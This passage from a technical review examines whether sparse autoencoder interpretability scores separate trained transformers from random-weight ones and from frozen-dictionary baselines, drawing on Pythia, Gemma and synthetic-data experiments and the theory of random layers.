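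The individual latents that Heap and colleagues print for Pythia-6.9B allow a rough numerical check. There are 16 for each version, two from each of eight layers. Averaged over all 16, the fuzzing AUROC is 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both re-randomised versions, 0.84 for step 0 and 0.49 for the noise control. Splitting the layers into an early and a late half gives a different picture. Each value below is an average over eight latents:

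| Version | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The trained model scores about 0.09 higher than the random ones in the early layers and about 0.09 lower in the late ones. Each gap is only a little over two standard errors, so the sizes are very uncertain. Still, the decline in the late layers matches what Heap and colleagues observed in their full sample. Opposite differences can cancel out and give two models the same average score, so results from this control are best reported layer by layer.

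The noise control shows that the pipeline doesn't give high scores to everything, but it is an easy baseline to beat because a latent only needs to respond consistently to some token. So although the random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control, only the gap between the random and trained models' scores shows how similar they are.

### Reconstruction and checks on the settings

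SAEs also reconstructed the activation vectors of the random models about as well as those of the trained model, and often much better than those of the noise control. In the larger models, the re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did, particularly in the total activation of the latents. Heap and colleagues think this is because the re-randomised versions kept the scale of the trained weights.

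One common measure of SAE quality has no useful meaning for a random model. The "loss recovered" score shows how much of the language model's predictive ability survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace them. A random model predicts text very badly in all three cases, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value.

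Heap and colleagues also varied the SAEs:

- Five random seeds on Pythia-70M gave a measure of the uncertainty in the results.
- Training on 1 billion tokens instead of 100 million left the pattern unchanged in Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.
- On Pythia-160M, SAEs with 16 to 128 times as many latents as vector entries, and with 16 or 32 active latents, kept the five versions in the same order.
- On Pythia-1B, a tiny SAE with only twice as many latents as vector entries, and four active at a time, reconstructed the activations much worse. Its interpretability scores were still similar.
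- An SAE trained on only 1 million tokens of Pythia-1B activations had slightly lower scores in the earliest layers and much lower ones in later layers.

The similarity between trained and random models therefore doesn't depend on one particular setting. The tiny SAE also shows that an SAE can have a good interpretability score despite poor reconstruction. The score does reflect some failures, though, since it dropped in later layers when the SAE had seen too little data.

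### The measure that does separate them

Token entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens, rose with depth in the trained model but stayed low at every layer in the random models. Among the printed latents, the trained model's average rises from 0.14 in the early layers to 0.52 in the late ones. Nine of its 16 printed latents have an entropy above 0.4, compared with none of the 48 from the random models.

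Entropy can't identify learned features by itself, because the noise control has high entropy throughout. Its latents are active on all kinds of tokens, with no describable pattern. Unlike the random models, the trained model has some latents with both high entropy and a high score, which means they are active on many tokens and still match their descriptions. When Heap and colleagues plotted the two measures for each latent, the random models' scores fell as entropy rose, and the trained model showed a weaker trend.

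In the printed sample, four of the trained model's latents have an entropy above 0.4 and an AUROC above 0.8. Searching for a single token would not reproduce at least two of them. One, at layer 16, has an AUROC of 0.96 and the description "numbers often used as identifiers". Its passages mostly contain street addresses in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany, so the latent may be more specific than the description. The other, at layer 20, is described as tracking parts of surnames, and its passages are about the actresses Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman.

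Some of the random models' latents aren't simple single-token latents either. By a rough count, 16 of the 48 have descriptions that list unrelated words, such as "audio" and "laid" (AUROC 0.98) or "looks" and "trail" (0.93). These 16 average an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the other 32, so they help the random models match the trained model's scores.

Some of the printed examples don't seem to match their descriptions. One latent is described as "polite expressions of gratitude", with an AUROC of 0.95, but its printed passages all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple". The explainer's input probably included other passages as well, or the page shows the wrong description.

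### How the published claim became narrower

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, concluded that random and trained transformers produce similarly interpretable latents across model sizes and layers. It suggested that SAEs may give only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute.

The ICLR 2026 version has a new title about the metrics instead of SAEs. According to its abstract, the scores and reconstruction metrics are similar for trained and random transformers "in many settings", and high average scores alone don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned and uses. Heap and colleagues now recommend treating the usual metrics as useful but insufficient, and routinely running random baselines alongside measures of how abstract the latents are.

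The narrower claim fits the evidence better. If SAEs found only properties of the text, the trained model's latents should look like the random models' latents at every layer, and they don't. The later version states that only transformers trained on natural language produce the more complex features. Entropy doesn't fully support that claim, because high entropy doesn't prove that a latent uses context.

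### Objections to the result

The models tested all come from the Pythia family and share a design and training data, so other families may behave differently. But Bricken and colleagues had already found the same effect in a very different set-up. They used a one-layer model, randomized it by shuffling the weights, trained their SAE on neuron activations instead of the residual stream, and had Claude predict activations token by token. The random model's median score was still at least as high as the trained model's, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to Pythia or to fuzzing.

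**A better explainer might well separate the trained model from the random ones.** At layer 28 of the trained Pythia-6.9B, all five printed passages for one latent are about the company Procter & Gamble. Llama described the latent as "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and it scored 0.71. A stronger explainer would almost certainly have named the company. The random models have less to gain, because a description that names a few words is often enough for their latents. The trained model's low scores in late layers could therefore partly reflect Llama's limits, and rerunning the evaluation with a current model as the explainer would be more useful than testing another Pythia size.

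Even so, this objection doesn't validate the scores that researchers have already published using explainers like Llama 3.1 70B, because a transformer with random weights can also reach 0.85 in that pipeline.

**The samples are too small to rule out small differences.** The printed AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.12 within a version. If the full samples are similar, the difference between two averages of 100 latents has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03. For Pythia-6.9B, with eight SAEs per version, pooling the layers reduces this to about 0.01. The margin can be wider with other tests. In a study of sparse models, Korznikov and colleagues report an average of 0.565 for 100 neurons, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.61, so the margin for a difference would be about 0.07. Samples of 100 are therefore large enough to rule out a big advantage for the trained model in a given layer,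 but not a small one. Showing that two scores are equal for practical purposes also requires a formal test, with the largest acceptable difference fixed beforehand.

Most of these margins reflect only the variation from the choice of latents. A different random draw of the weights or a new SAE could also change the averages, but Heap and colleagues ran several seeds only on the smallest model.

The test items are too easy, and subtracting the token-only baseline from each score corrects for this better than using harder items. Harder items wouldn't necessarily help the trained model's average, since the random model still came out ahead when Bricken and colleagues used near misses. With the baseline subtracted, a random model's latent for "vegetables" gets no credit, while a trained model's latent for street addresses does.

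### Choosing how to randomise

The right kind of random weights depends on the claim that the evaluator wants to test.

The most direct baseline for testing whether training produced a result is the same model's weights from step 0, before it saw any text. These are available only if the developer saved and published them, as Pythia's developers did. Trained weights usually have a different overall magnitude, so a difference in scores could come from the scale of the activations instead of anything the model learned.

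To test whether the arrangement of the trained weights matters, researchers can shuffle the entries of each matrix or draw new ones with the same mean and variance. Both methods keep the scale roughly the same. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists shuffling and drawing new random weights as the two standard options for saliency maps. Shuffling matches the trained weights more closely because it also preserves unusually large values, which a normal distribution with the same variance would rarely produce. It works for any model with public weights and is a good default.

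Trained embeddings already contain information about word meaning. Keeping them and randomising all other weights shows how high the scores can get without learned processing in the layers. This is usually the most demanding random-weight baseline for claims about the model's computation.

An evaluator can also randomise part of the model, following Adebayo and colleagues. Their cascade started at the output, but for an SAE it should start at the SAE's own layer and move down towards the embeddings. The activations at layer 12, for example, depend only on the embeddings and the layers up to that point, so randomising layers 13 and above can't change the latents of an SAE at layer 12.

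Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on images with randomly permuted labels, which forced the classifiers to memorise the answers. A similar control would train a language model on text with its words in random order. The model would learn how common each token is but nothing about context, so it could show which latents come from token frequencies alone. This takes much more compute than using random weights because it requires training the language model again.

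If there is time for only two random versions, a good pair is a shuffled model that keeps its trained embeddings and one whose embeddings are shuffled too. The difference between their scores shows how much the learned embeddings contribute. The noise control is a useful third, to check that the pipeline gives chance scores when there is nothing to find.

### Keeping everything else the same

The evaluator has to train a new SAE on the random model's activations. Reusing the trained model's SAE would instead test whether that SAE transfers to activations unlike those it was trained on. The new SAE needs the same width, L0, training text and number of training tokens as the trained model's SAE.

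Matching L0 takes some care if the SAE uses a sparsity penalty. Doubling the activations quadruples the squared reconstruction error but only doubles the penalty, so the same $\lambda$ produces less sparse latents. Scaling both models' activation vectors to the same average length before training removes most of this problem, and the evaluator can then adjust $\lambda$ until the L0s match. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, like those of Heap and colleagues, avoid the problem.

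The scoring should also be identical for all versions. It helps to shuffle their latents together and hide each latent's origin from any human who reviews the descriptions. The share of latents that activate too rarely to score also matters, because it may differ between the random and trained models.

A useful report gives the distribution of scores, the token entropy and the token-only baseline for each layer of every version of the model. Evaluators need at least two or three random draws of the weights to show how much the result depends on the draw. This is practical for small models. Heap and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one A100 GPU for each version of Pythia-1B and about 70 hours for each version of Pythia-6.9B. For a larger model, an evaluator can limit the control to one early, one middle and one late layer, since the difference between the trained and random models changes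 most with depth.

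## Why random transformers yield readable features

The random Pythia models probably scored about as well as the trained one because each token has a consistent vector, which the random layers preserve. Heap and colleagues consider whether the sparse structure that reaches the SAE is already in the input and survives the random layers, or whether those layers create or strengthen it. They found some support for both possibilities in small artificial experiments and left open which matters more in a transformer.

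### Token identity in the residual stream

A transformer's input is extremely sparse, because only one of Pythia's roughly 50,000 token embeddings is present at each position. A random model's embeddings contain no information about meaning, but the explainer can get that from the text. In the printed sample from Pythia-6.9B, keeping the trained embeddings didn't raise the re-randomised model's average score, so learned word meanings seem to add little.

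The embedding also stays in the residual stream, and random attention doesn't necessarily obscure it. If attention is spread evenly, each layer adds an average of the preceding tokens' vectors. An average of 30 unrelated vectors is about 0.18 times as long as one of them, so the current token can remain dominant. Attention may be less evenly spread in random models that keep the scale of the trained weights.

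In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed SAE latents in Pythia-410M from random initialization to the end of training. They trained SAEs on a series of checkpoints, starting each SAE from the previous one. At initialization, there were already latents for single tokens, but most other latents looked like noise. Latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication, appeared only during training.

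They also checked this on the model's own activation vectors. For each latent, they took the 25 or so text positions that activated it most at the end of training and measured how similar the model's vectors at those positions were to each other earlier in training, compared with vectors at random positions. For single-token latents, the similarity was typically high from the start, as expected when the positions share an embedding. For concept latents, it started lower and rose gradually, so the random model had not yet grouped those positions together.

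Token identity may also explain why some of the random models' latents respond to several unrelated words, such as "looks" and "trail". The SAEs kept 32 latents active on every token. If the active latents depended only on the current token, 50,000 distinct tokens would produce 1.6 million token-latent pairs, an average of about six tokens for each of the 262,144 latents. Many latents would therefore have to respond to unrelated words.

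### What the noise control shows

The noise control, in which tokens have no consistent vector, scored at chance even though its layers were trained. High scores therefore require an input with a stable connection to the text.

However, the noise control can't distinguish preserved sparsity from added sparsity. Its input contains no information about the text, so it would score near chance under either explanation, however sparse the activations were. Its layers are also trained, unlike those of the random models, so it differs from them in two ways at once.

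Its reconstruction results are more informative. Heap and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is the hardest input for an SAE and should become easier to reconstruct as it passes through the layers. But reconstruction error tended to rise with depth in the noise control, while it fell in the other versions. This is evidence against the idea that transformer layers generally turn unstructured input into sparse activations, but only mild evidence, because the layers were trained and longer activation vectors can increase the error by themselves.

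A better test would feed a random transformer a mixture of each token's fixed vector and fresh noise. If token identity explains the scores, they should fall towards chance as the share of noise increases.

### How a random layer preserves sparse structure

Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions plus noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ is a list of strengths that are mostly zero, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the result is

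$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying $x$ by $W$ leaves the sparse list $z$ unchanged. It replaces each direction $d_i$ with $Wd_i$ and changes the noise covariance to $W\Sigma W^\top$. An SAE trained on $Wx$ could therefore learn latents that are active on the same tokens as before, and their descriptions would score the same.

The algebra holds for any $W$, including one that maps all the directions so close together that no SAE could separate them, but random matrices rarely do this. If $W$ has $m$ rows of independent Gaussian entries, the cosine between two perpendicular directions changes by only about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.04 for $m = 512$.

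A real layer also contains nonlinear steps such as ReLU. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, studied what a random layer with ReLU does to the distances and angles between its inputs. Their formula for distances had a sign error, which Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, corrected. For inputs $x$ and $y$ at an angle $\theta$, the expected squared distance after the layer is

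$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-y\rVert^2 - \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert\,\psi(\theta), \qquad \psi(\theta) = \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

This is always between a quarter and a half of the original squared distance, so distinct inputs stay distinct. The cosine of the new angle is approximately $\cos\theta + \psi(\theta)$. An angle of 30° shrinks to about 28°, 90° to about 71°, and 180° to about 90°. The order of the angles stays the same, but unrelated inputs become more alike. After three such layers, two perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0.60.

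Under the corrected formula, random layers shrink large angles the most, so they pull dissimilar inputs together more than similar ones. The original formula implied the opposite, which would have helped sort text into categories. Random layers can preserve groups that exist in the input, but this result gives no reason to expect them to sharpen those groups.

Giryes and colleagues also prove that the input of a wide random layer can be approximately recovered from its output. For inputs that combine $k$ out of $L$ possible directions, the error is of order $\sqrt{k\log(L/k)/m}$, so sparser inputs can be recovered more accurately.

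With ReLU, however, the outputs of separate causes no longer simply add. If only one cause is present at a time, each still produces its own fixed output direction. If two perpendicular causes of equal strength are present, the output differs from the sum of their separate outputs, and for a random layer this difference accounts for about 18% of the output's squared length. Each position has only one current token, so token identity is close to the first case and should survive random layers particularly well. The residual stream also helps by keeping a copy of the layer's input.

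### Apparent sparsity from random layers

Heap and colleagues used artificial data to test whether random layers add sparsity. They drew 512 feature directions at random in a 256-dimensional space, and each data point combined an average of five of them. They passed the data through a two-layer random network with 1,024 hidden units and trained separate SAEs on its inputs and outputs. As a control, they repeated this with Gaussian data that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse causes.

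For the inputs, they could compare the SAE's decoder directions with the true ones. With enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered the true directions almost perfectly. For the outputs, they had no true directions to compare against, so they measured how sparse the latents' activations were at a given reconstruction accuracy.

Before the data passed through the random network, the SAEs needed far less activation to reconstruct the sparse data than the Gaussian data. Afterwards, the sparse data had only a slight advantage. Heap and colleagues take this to suggest that a random network's outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input. They also tested GloVe vectors, which are numerical representations of words learned from how often words occur together. These had a smaller advantage over Gaussian data than the artificial features did, and both became easier to reconstruct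 sparsely after a random network. The GloVe experiment used a single random seed.

But sparse reconstruction is only indirect evidence that the underlying causes are sparse. Suppose Gaussian data vary along only five of the 256 dimensions. Ten latents, one for each direction along each axis, can reconstruct every point perfectly with five active at a time. This reconstruction is as sparse as the artificial data, even though none of the five underlying quantities is ever switched off. A random network moves data towards this case because it stretches some directions more than others, which concentrates the variance in fewer directions.

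The sparsity measure in the main results may also favour the outputs. Heap and colleagues divide the sum of the latents' activations by the square root of their Euclidean length. Taken literally, this formula gives half the value when every activation shrinks to a quarter of its size, even though no latent turns off. A random network that shrinks its inputs would then seem to make them sparser. Their plots against the number of active latents avoid this problem.

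A more direct test is to pass each true feature through the random network on its own and check whether the SAE trained on the network's outputs has a latent in the resulting direction. If it does, the network has preserved the true features. If the SAE reconstructs the outputs well but none of its latents match these directions, the sparsity came from somewhere else. The network in this test should also have a residual connection, which the small network lacked.

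### Algorithms in random transformers

Random transformers can perform algorithmic tasks as well as keep tokens apart. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings and output layer of two-layer transformers and left the layers between them random. With vectors of 1,024 entries, these models reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence. Some of their attention patterns resembled those of fully trained models.

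Zhong and Andreas attribute this to "subspace selection". The trained embeddings steer the activations into a few directions in which the random layers already compute something useful. In the modular addition models, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variance in the embeddings, whereas the ten most variable entries accounted for only 3%. The method works much worse when a task needs many directions. Random transformers memorised 5% of a set of arbitrary associations, compared with 80% for fully trained ones, and were far worse at predicting the next word in children's stories.

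In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) provide a theoretical basis by proving that a sufficiently wide random transformer without feed-forward layers can almost surely reproduce any narrower one with the same number of layers and attention heads, given the right embedding. But the width their proof requires grows exponentially with depth. For six layers of eight heads, as in Pythia-70M, it exceeds $8^6$, or 262,144, while Pythia-70M's width is 512.

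Neither result shows that the random Pythia models were running algorithms, because nobody had trained their embeddings to work with the random layers. In the closest comparison, Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer. Accuracy was 0.4% on new modular additions, 18% on finding the marked value and 27% on ten-digit addition, but 92% on parentheses. Without suitable embeddings, a random transformer's activations rarely contain the answer in a form that a simple readout can use. Token identity is therefore a more plausible source of the random transformer's readable latents than hidden algorithms.

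### If the SAE is describing the random model correctly

The least alarming interpretation is that the SAE correctly describes the simple computation a random transformer performs, a possibility Heap and colleagues also raise. The random model does keep "trainers" distinct from other words, and the SAE has found the direction that separates it. The high score is then correct, though the fact it reflects is uninteresting, and a method that scored at chance on the same model would be missing real structure.

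If this is right, the random-transformer result shows only that a latent can be readable without reflecting anything the transformer learned, not that SAEs or their scores are broken. The token-only baseline should then come close to the random model's scores, and a latent's decoder direction should match the vector that its token produces at that layer when presented alone.

Another prediction is that SAEs trained with different random seeds should find the same latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this on GPT-2 with 96 SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent of the trained model recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Latents from a random GPT-2 also had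 high detection scores, but they didn't recur.

This is a problem for the strongest form of the interpretation, that every latent is a real unit of the random model, but less of a problem for the claim that SAEs recover token identity. The SAEs in the main experiment had 16,384 latents, with 64 active on each token. If SAEs of that size encoded only the current token, each latent would be active on an average of almost 200 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and there are many equally good ways to group the tokens.

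Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar effect in artificial data whose true features were confined to relatively few dimensions. Different SAEs recovered the same region of the space but divided it into different latents. An SAE trained on a random transformer may likewise accurately reflect that the model keeps tokens distinct, while the set of tokens that activates each latent depends on the SAE's random seed.

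## Testing the dictionary against random baselines

The random transformer tests whether the language model learned what the latents track. Another control keeps the trained language model but randomises part of the SAE, to test whether SAE training was needed to find those latents. If a largely random dictionary (the SAE's set of decoder directions) scores as well as a learned one, a high score is no evidence that SAE training found anything, however much the language model has learned.

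### Three ways to freeze an SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced three frozen baselines.

| Baseline | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Trained | Fixed at random directions |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Trained, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction |
| Frozen encoder | Fixed at random values | Trained |

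Interpretability scores use only the activations, which come from the encoder, so freezing the decoder affects them only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a control that shuffles a trained SAE's decoder directions among the latents, which would ruin the reconstruction but leave every detection score unchanged. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter baseline for an interpretability score.

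The random directions can also contain some information about the model. For the frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real activation vectors, so they tend to point in the directions in which the activations vary most. For the other two baselines, all directions were equally likely.

They trained two common kinds of SAE: BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent. The activations came from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents, and the main comparisons used an L0 of 160, for an average density of about 0.002.

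### Interpretability scores

Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 random latents from each SAE, leaving out any with an activation frequency below one in a million. GPT-4o mini described each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly. It then used the description to classify 50 passages that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that don't. The score for this detection test is plain accuracy, with a chance level of 0.5.

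The trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 0.87, perhaps because an average near 0.875 was rounded differently, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, as Heap and colleagues' printed latents do, the difference between two averages of 200 latents has a 95% margin of error of about 0.024, so the trained SAE's lead could be anything from zero to about 0.05.

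The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. It is an exception to Korznikov and colleagues' general claim that frozen SAEs are nearly as interpretable as trained ones. Its result fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that an SAE with entirely random weights had a median detection score of 0.54. The average for the frozen decoder appears only in a chart.

Even so, some of the frozen encoder's latents had clear descriptions, such as "names of sports teams". As Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT, the texts furthest along a random direction often have something in common. A description of those texts will probably fit the latent's strongest activations but not the weaker activations that this test also includes.

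### Probing and causal editing

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the SAEs on two tests that don't use descriptions. Sparse probing finds the latents that best separate texts with a given property, such as positive reviews, and trains a simple classifier on them. Causal editing changes latents to alter the model's answer about one fact, such as which country Paris is in. The score averages how often that answer changes and how often answers about other facts on the same subject, such as the language Parisians speak, stay the same.

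These results are for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
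| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Using the best baseline for each test, the abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on all three tests, and all of them fall further behind when the probe uses five latents.

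The causal-editing scores are easier to interpret relative to 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing scores 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for preserving the others, which averages 0.5. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that level and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so a close match between trained SAEs and baselines there is little evidence of how well the baselines work.

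In probing with one latent, the best baseline at layer 19 scored 0.05 below the trained SAE for BatchTopK and 0.08 below for JumpReLU. In Llama, the gaps were 0.01 and 0.03. The standard deviations across runs were as high as 0.05, so the small gaps could be due to chance, but they don't prove that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

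The argument for the headline claim depends mostly on the soft-frozen decoder, which Korznikov and colleagues describe as making vanishingly small adjustments to random directions. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. So the SAE almost certainly can't have a latent pointing exactly at a given feature, though it can still have one pointing roughly towards it.

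Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, a scaling that *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also gives for its artificial features. For Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is 0.02. If a decoder direction starts at a cosine of $c$ to a feature and must stay within a cosine of $\tau$ of its starting point, the highest cosine it can reach with the feature is

$$\tau c + \sqrt{(1-\tau^2)(1-c^2)}$$

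With $c = 0.02$, different limits give:

| Required cosine with the start, $\tau$ | Largest turn | Best possible cosine with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0° | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.62 |

A soft-frozen latent can therefore move from almost no alignment with a feature to a cosine of 0.62. One that starts from the nearest of the 73,728 random directions, at a cosine of about 0.09, can reach 0.67.

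The reconstruction results suggest that the soft-frozen SAE used this freedom. With the same kind of random start, explained variance was 0.43 for the fully frozen decoder, 0.79 for the soft-frozen one and 0.85 for the trained SAE. The soft-frozen decoder therefore achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from training the decoder while staying within the 37° limit. In causal editing, it achieved the full improvement.

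The soft-frozen decoder is better seen as an SAE with restricted training than as a random SAE. Its results show that an SAE can score well when its decoder directions only loosely match the model's features, but not that it can do so without learning.

### When reconstruction converges before the directions

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, yet most decoder directions were still close to their starting directions. After 10%, most had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their starting directions. The researchers see this as "lazy training", in which an SAE improves by making small changes to random directions instead of discovering new ones.

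However, an SAE can keep learning after its reconstruction stops improving. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measures how similar the decoder directions are between SAEs trained with different random seeds. For a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. For a late layer of Pythia-410M, it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value after enough training.

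*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when SAEs are trained with little compute, the similarity between decoders from different seeds can stay within 1.5% of the random value even when reconstruction appears to have converged. A trained SAE may therefore resemble a frozen baseline partly because its training stopped too early. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. Comparing two seeds of the trained SAE would show whether its directions had stabilized by that point.

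### Recovering known features

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from known features. They counted a feature as recovered if a decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. In the more realistic version, some features were active far more often than others. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK, the fourth design tested, recovered up to 43%. The recovered features were mostly the frequently active ones.

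An SAE can have high explained variance and low recovery when some features are much more common than others. Suppose there are 1,000 features of equal strength, and the $i$-th most common is active with a frequency proportional to $1/i$. The 90 most common features then account for 68% of all activations. An SAE that learned only those would recover 9% of the features and still reconstruct most of the data. Low recovery is a serious problem for anyone looking for rare features, but it doesn't mean that the latents the SAE did learn are spurious.

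When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and the other three designs recovered almost none, so frequency can't explain the difference. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether the limit on active latents applies to each token or to the average over a batch. Such a small change is unlikely to make the features unrecoverable in principle, so the other designs probably failed because of how they trained on these data.

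The artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike real features. The revised paper therefore adds a test on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the other three designs. All four designs explained at least 84% of the variance.

On Gemma, frozen TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as a fully trained one, just as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's good results on artificial data don't carry over to language models. TopK may instead recover more real features in language models too, but the usual metrics are too insensitive to show it.

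### How others have used the result

In February 2026, a summary accompanying *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* described SAEs as "barely better than random baselines". The paper's ICML 2026 abstract makes the narrower claim that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and it specifies that the low recovery applied to three of the four designs. The revised paper adds a protocol for reading the gaps between SAEs and baselines metric by metric instead of as a single pass or fail. This is the right way to read the results table, because the ranking of the baselines changes from one column to the next.

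Later papers have tended to accept the result. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cites it as evidence that high scores can arise from directions that barely move from their random starting points. "Barely" is too strong, since the directions can turn by up to 37°. But Shi and colleagues use the result to support the weaker claim that a latent can have an accurate description even if the network doesn't use what it represents, and that claim still holds.

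### Tests that separate trained from random dictionaries

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had given frozen decoders a more demanding test in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They tried to change how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" by editing only a few latents. SAEs trained on such sentences did much better than versions with frozen decoders. But the frozen versions did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general web text, so a trained SAE can lose its advantage when its training text is very different from the task.

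Makelov and colleagues used optimisation, not descriptions, to choose which latents to edit. Their test therefore measures whether a few directions are enough to control the model, which a readable set of activating passages can't establish.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced an SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072 latents). On biomedical term-matching tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first. The trained and random versions both gave more weight to rarer latents, so this weighting can't explain the difference.

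The comparison also shows that sparsity is hard to match. The random encoder averaged 123 active latents, close to the SAE's 128, but its median was 50, and 11% of its latents were never active in the sample used to set the threshold. The random encoder used a single threshold for all latents, whereas the SAE had one for each. Part of the trained SAE's lead could come from this difference.

A baseline dictionary doesn't have to be random. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds one without SAE training, from the matrix that Gemma 3 4B uses to turn its final vector into next-word scores. In sparse probing, this dictionary kept 92% to 100% of the trained SAE's accuracy above chance. Probing accuracy therefore doesn't require an SAE, but this test can't show whether the underlying information was learned, because the matrix was trained as part of the language model.

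Work on image models gives the clearest evidence that the choice of metric matters. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared trained SAEs with untrained ones on CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image models. Most existing metrics did not reliably tell them apart. Only their own two did:

- The matching score finds, for each property that people have labelled in the images, the group of latents whose combined activity fits the labels best. It then averages the F1 scores.
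- The perturbation score uses pairs of images that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. It checks whether the latents matched to that property switch on or off as expected.

Both metrics compare the latents with facts chosen in advance, such as the board positions in the chess and Othello experiments. By contrast, a description written after looking at a latent's activations can be fitted to whatever the latent does.

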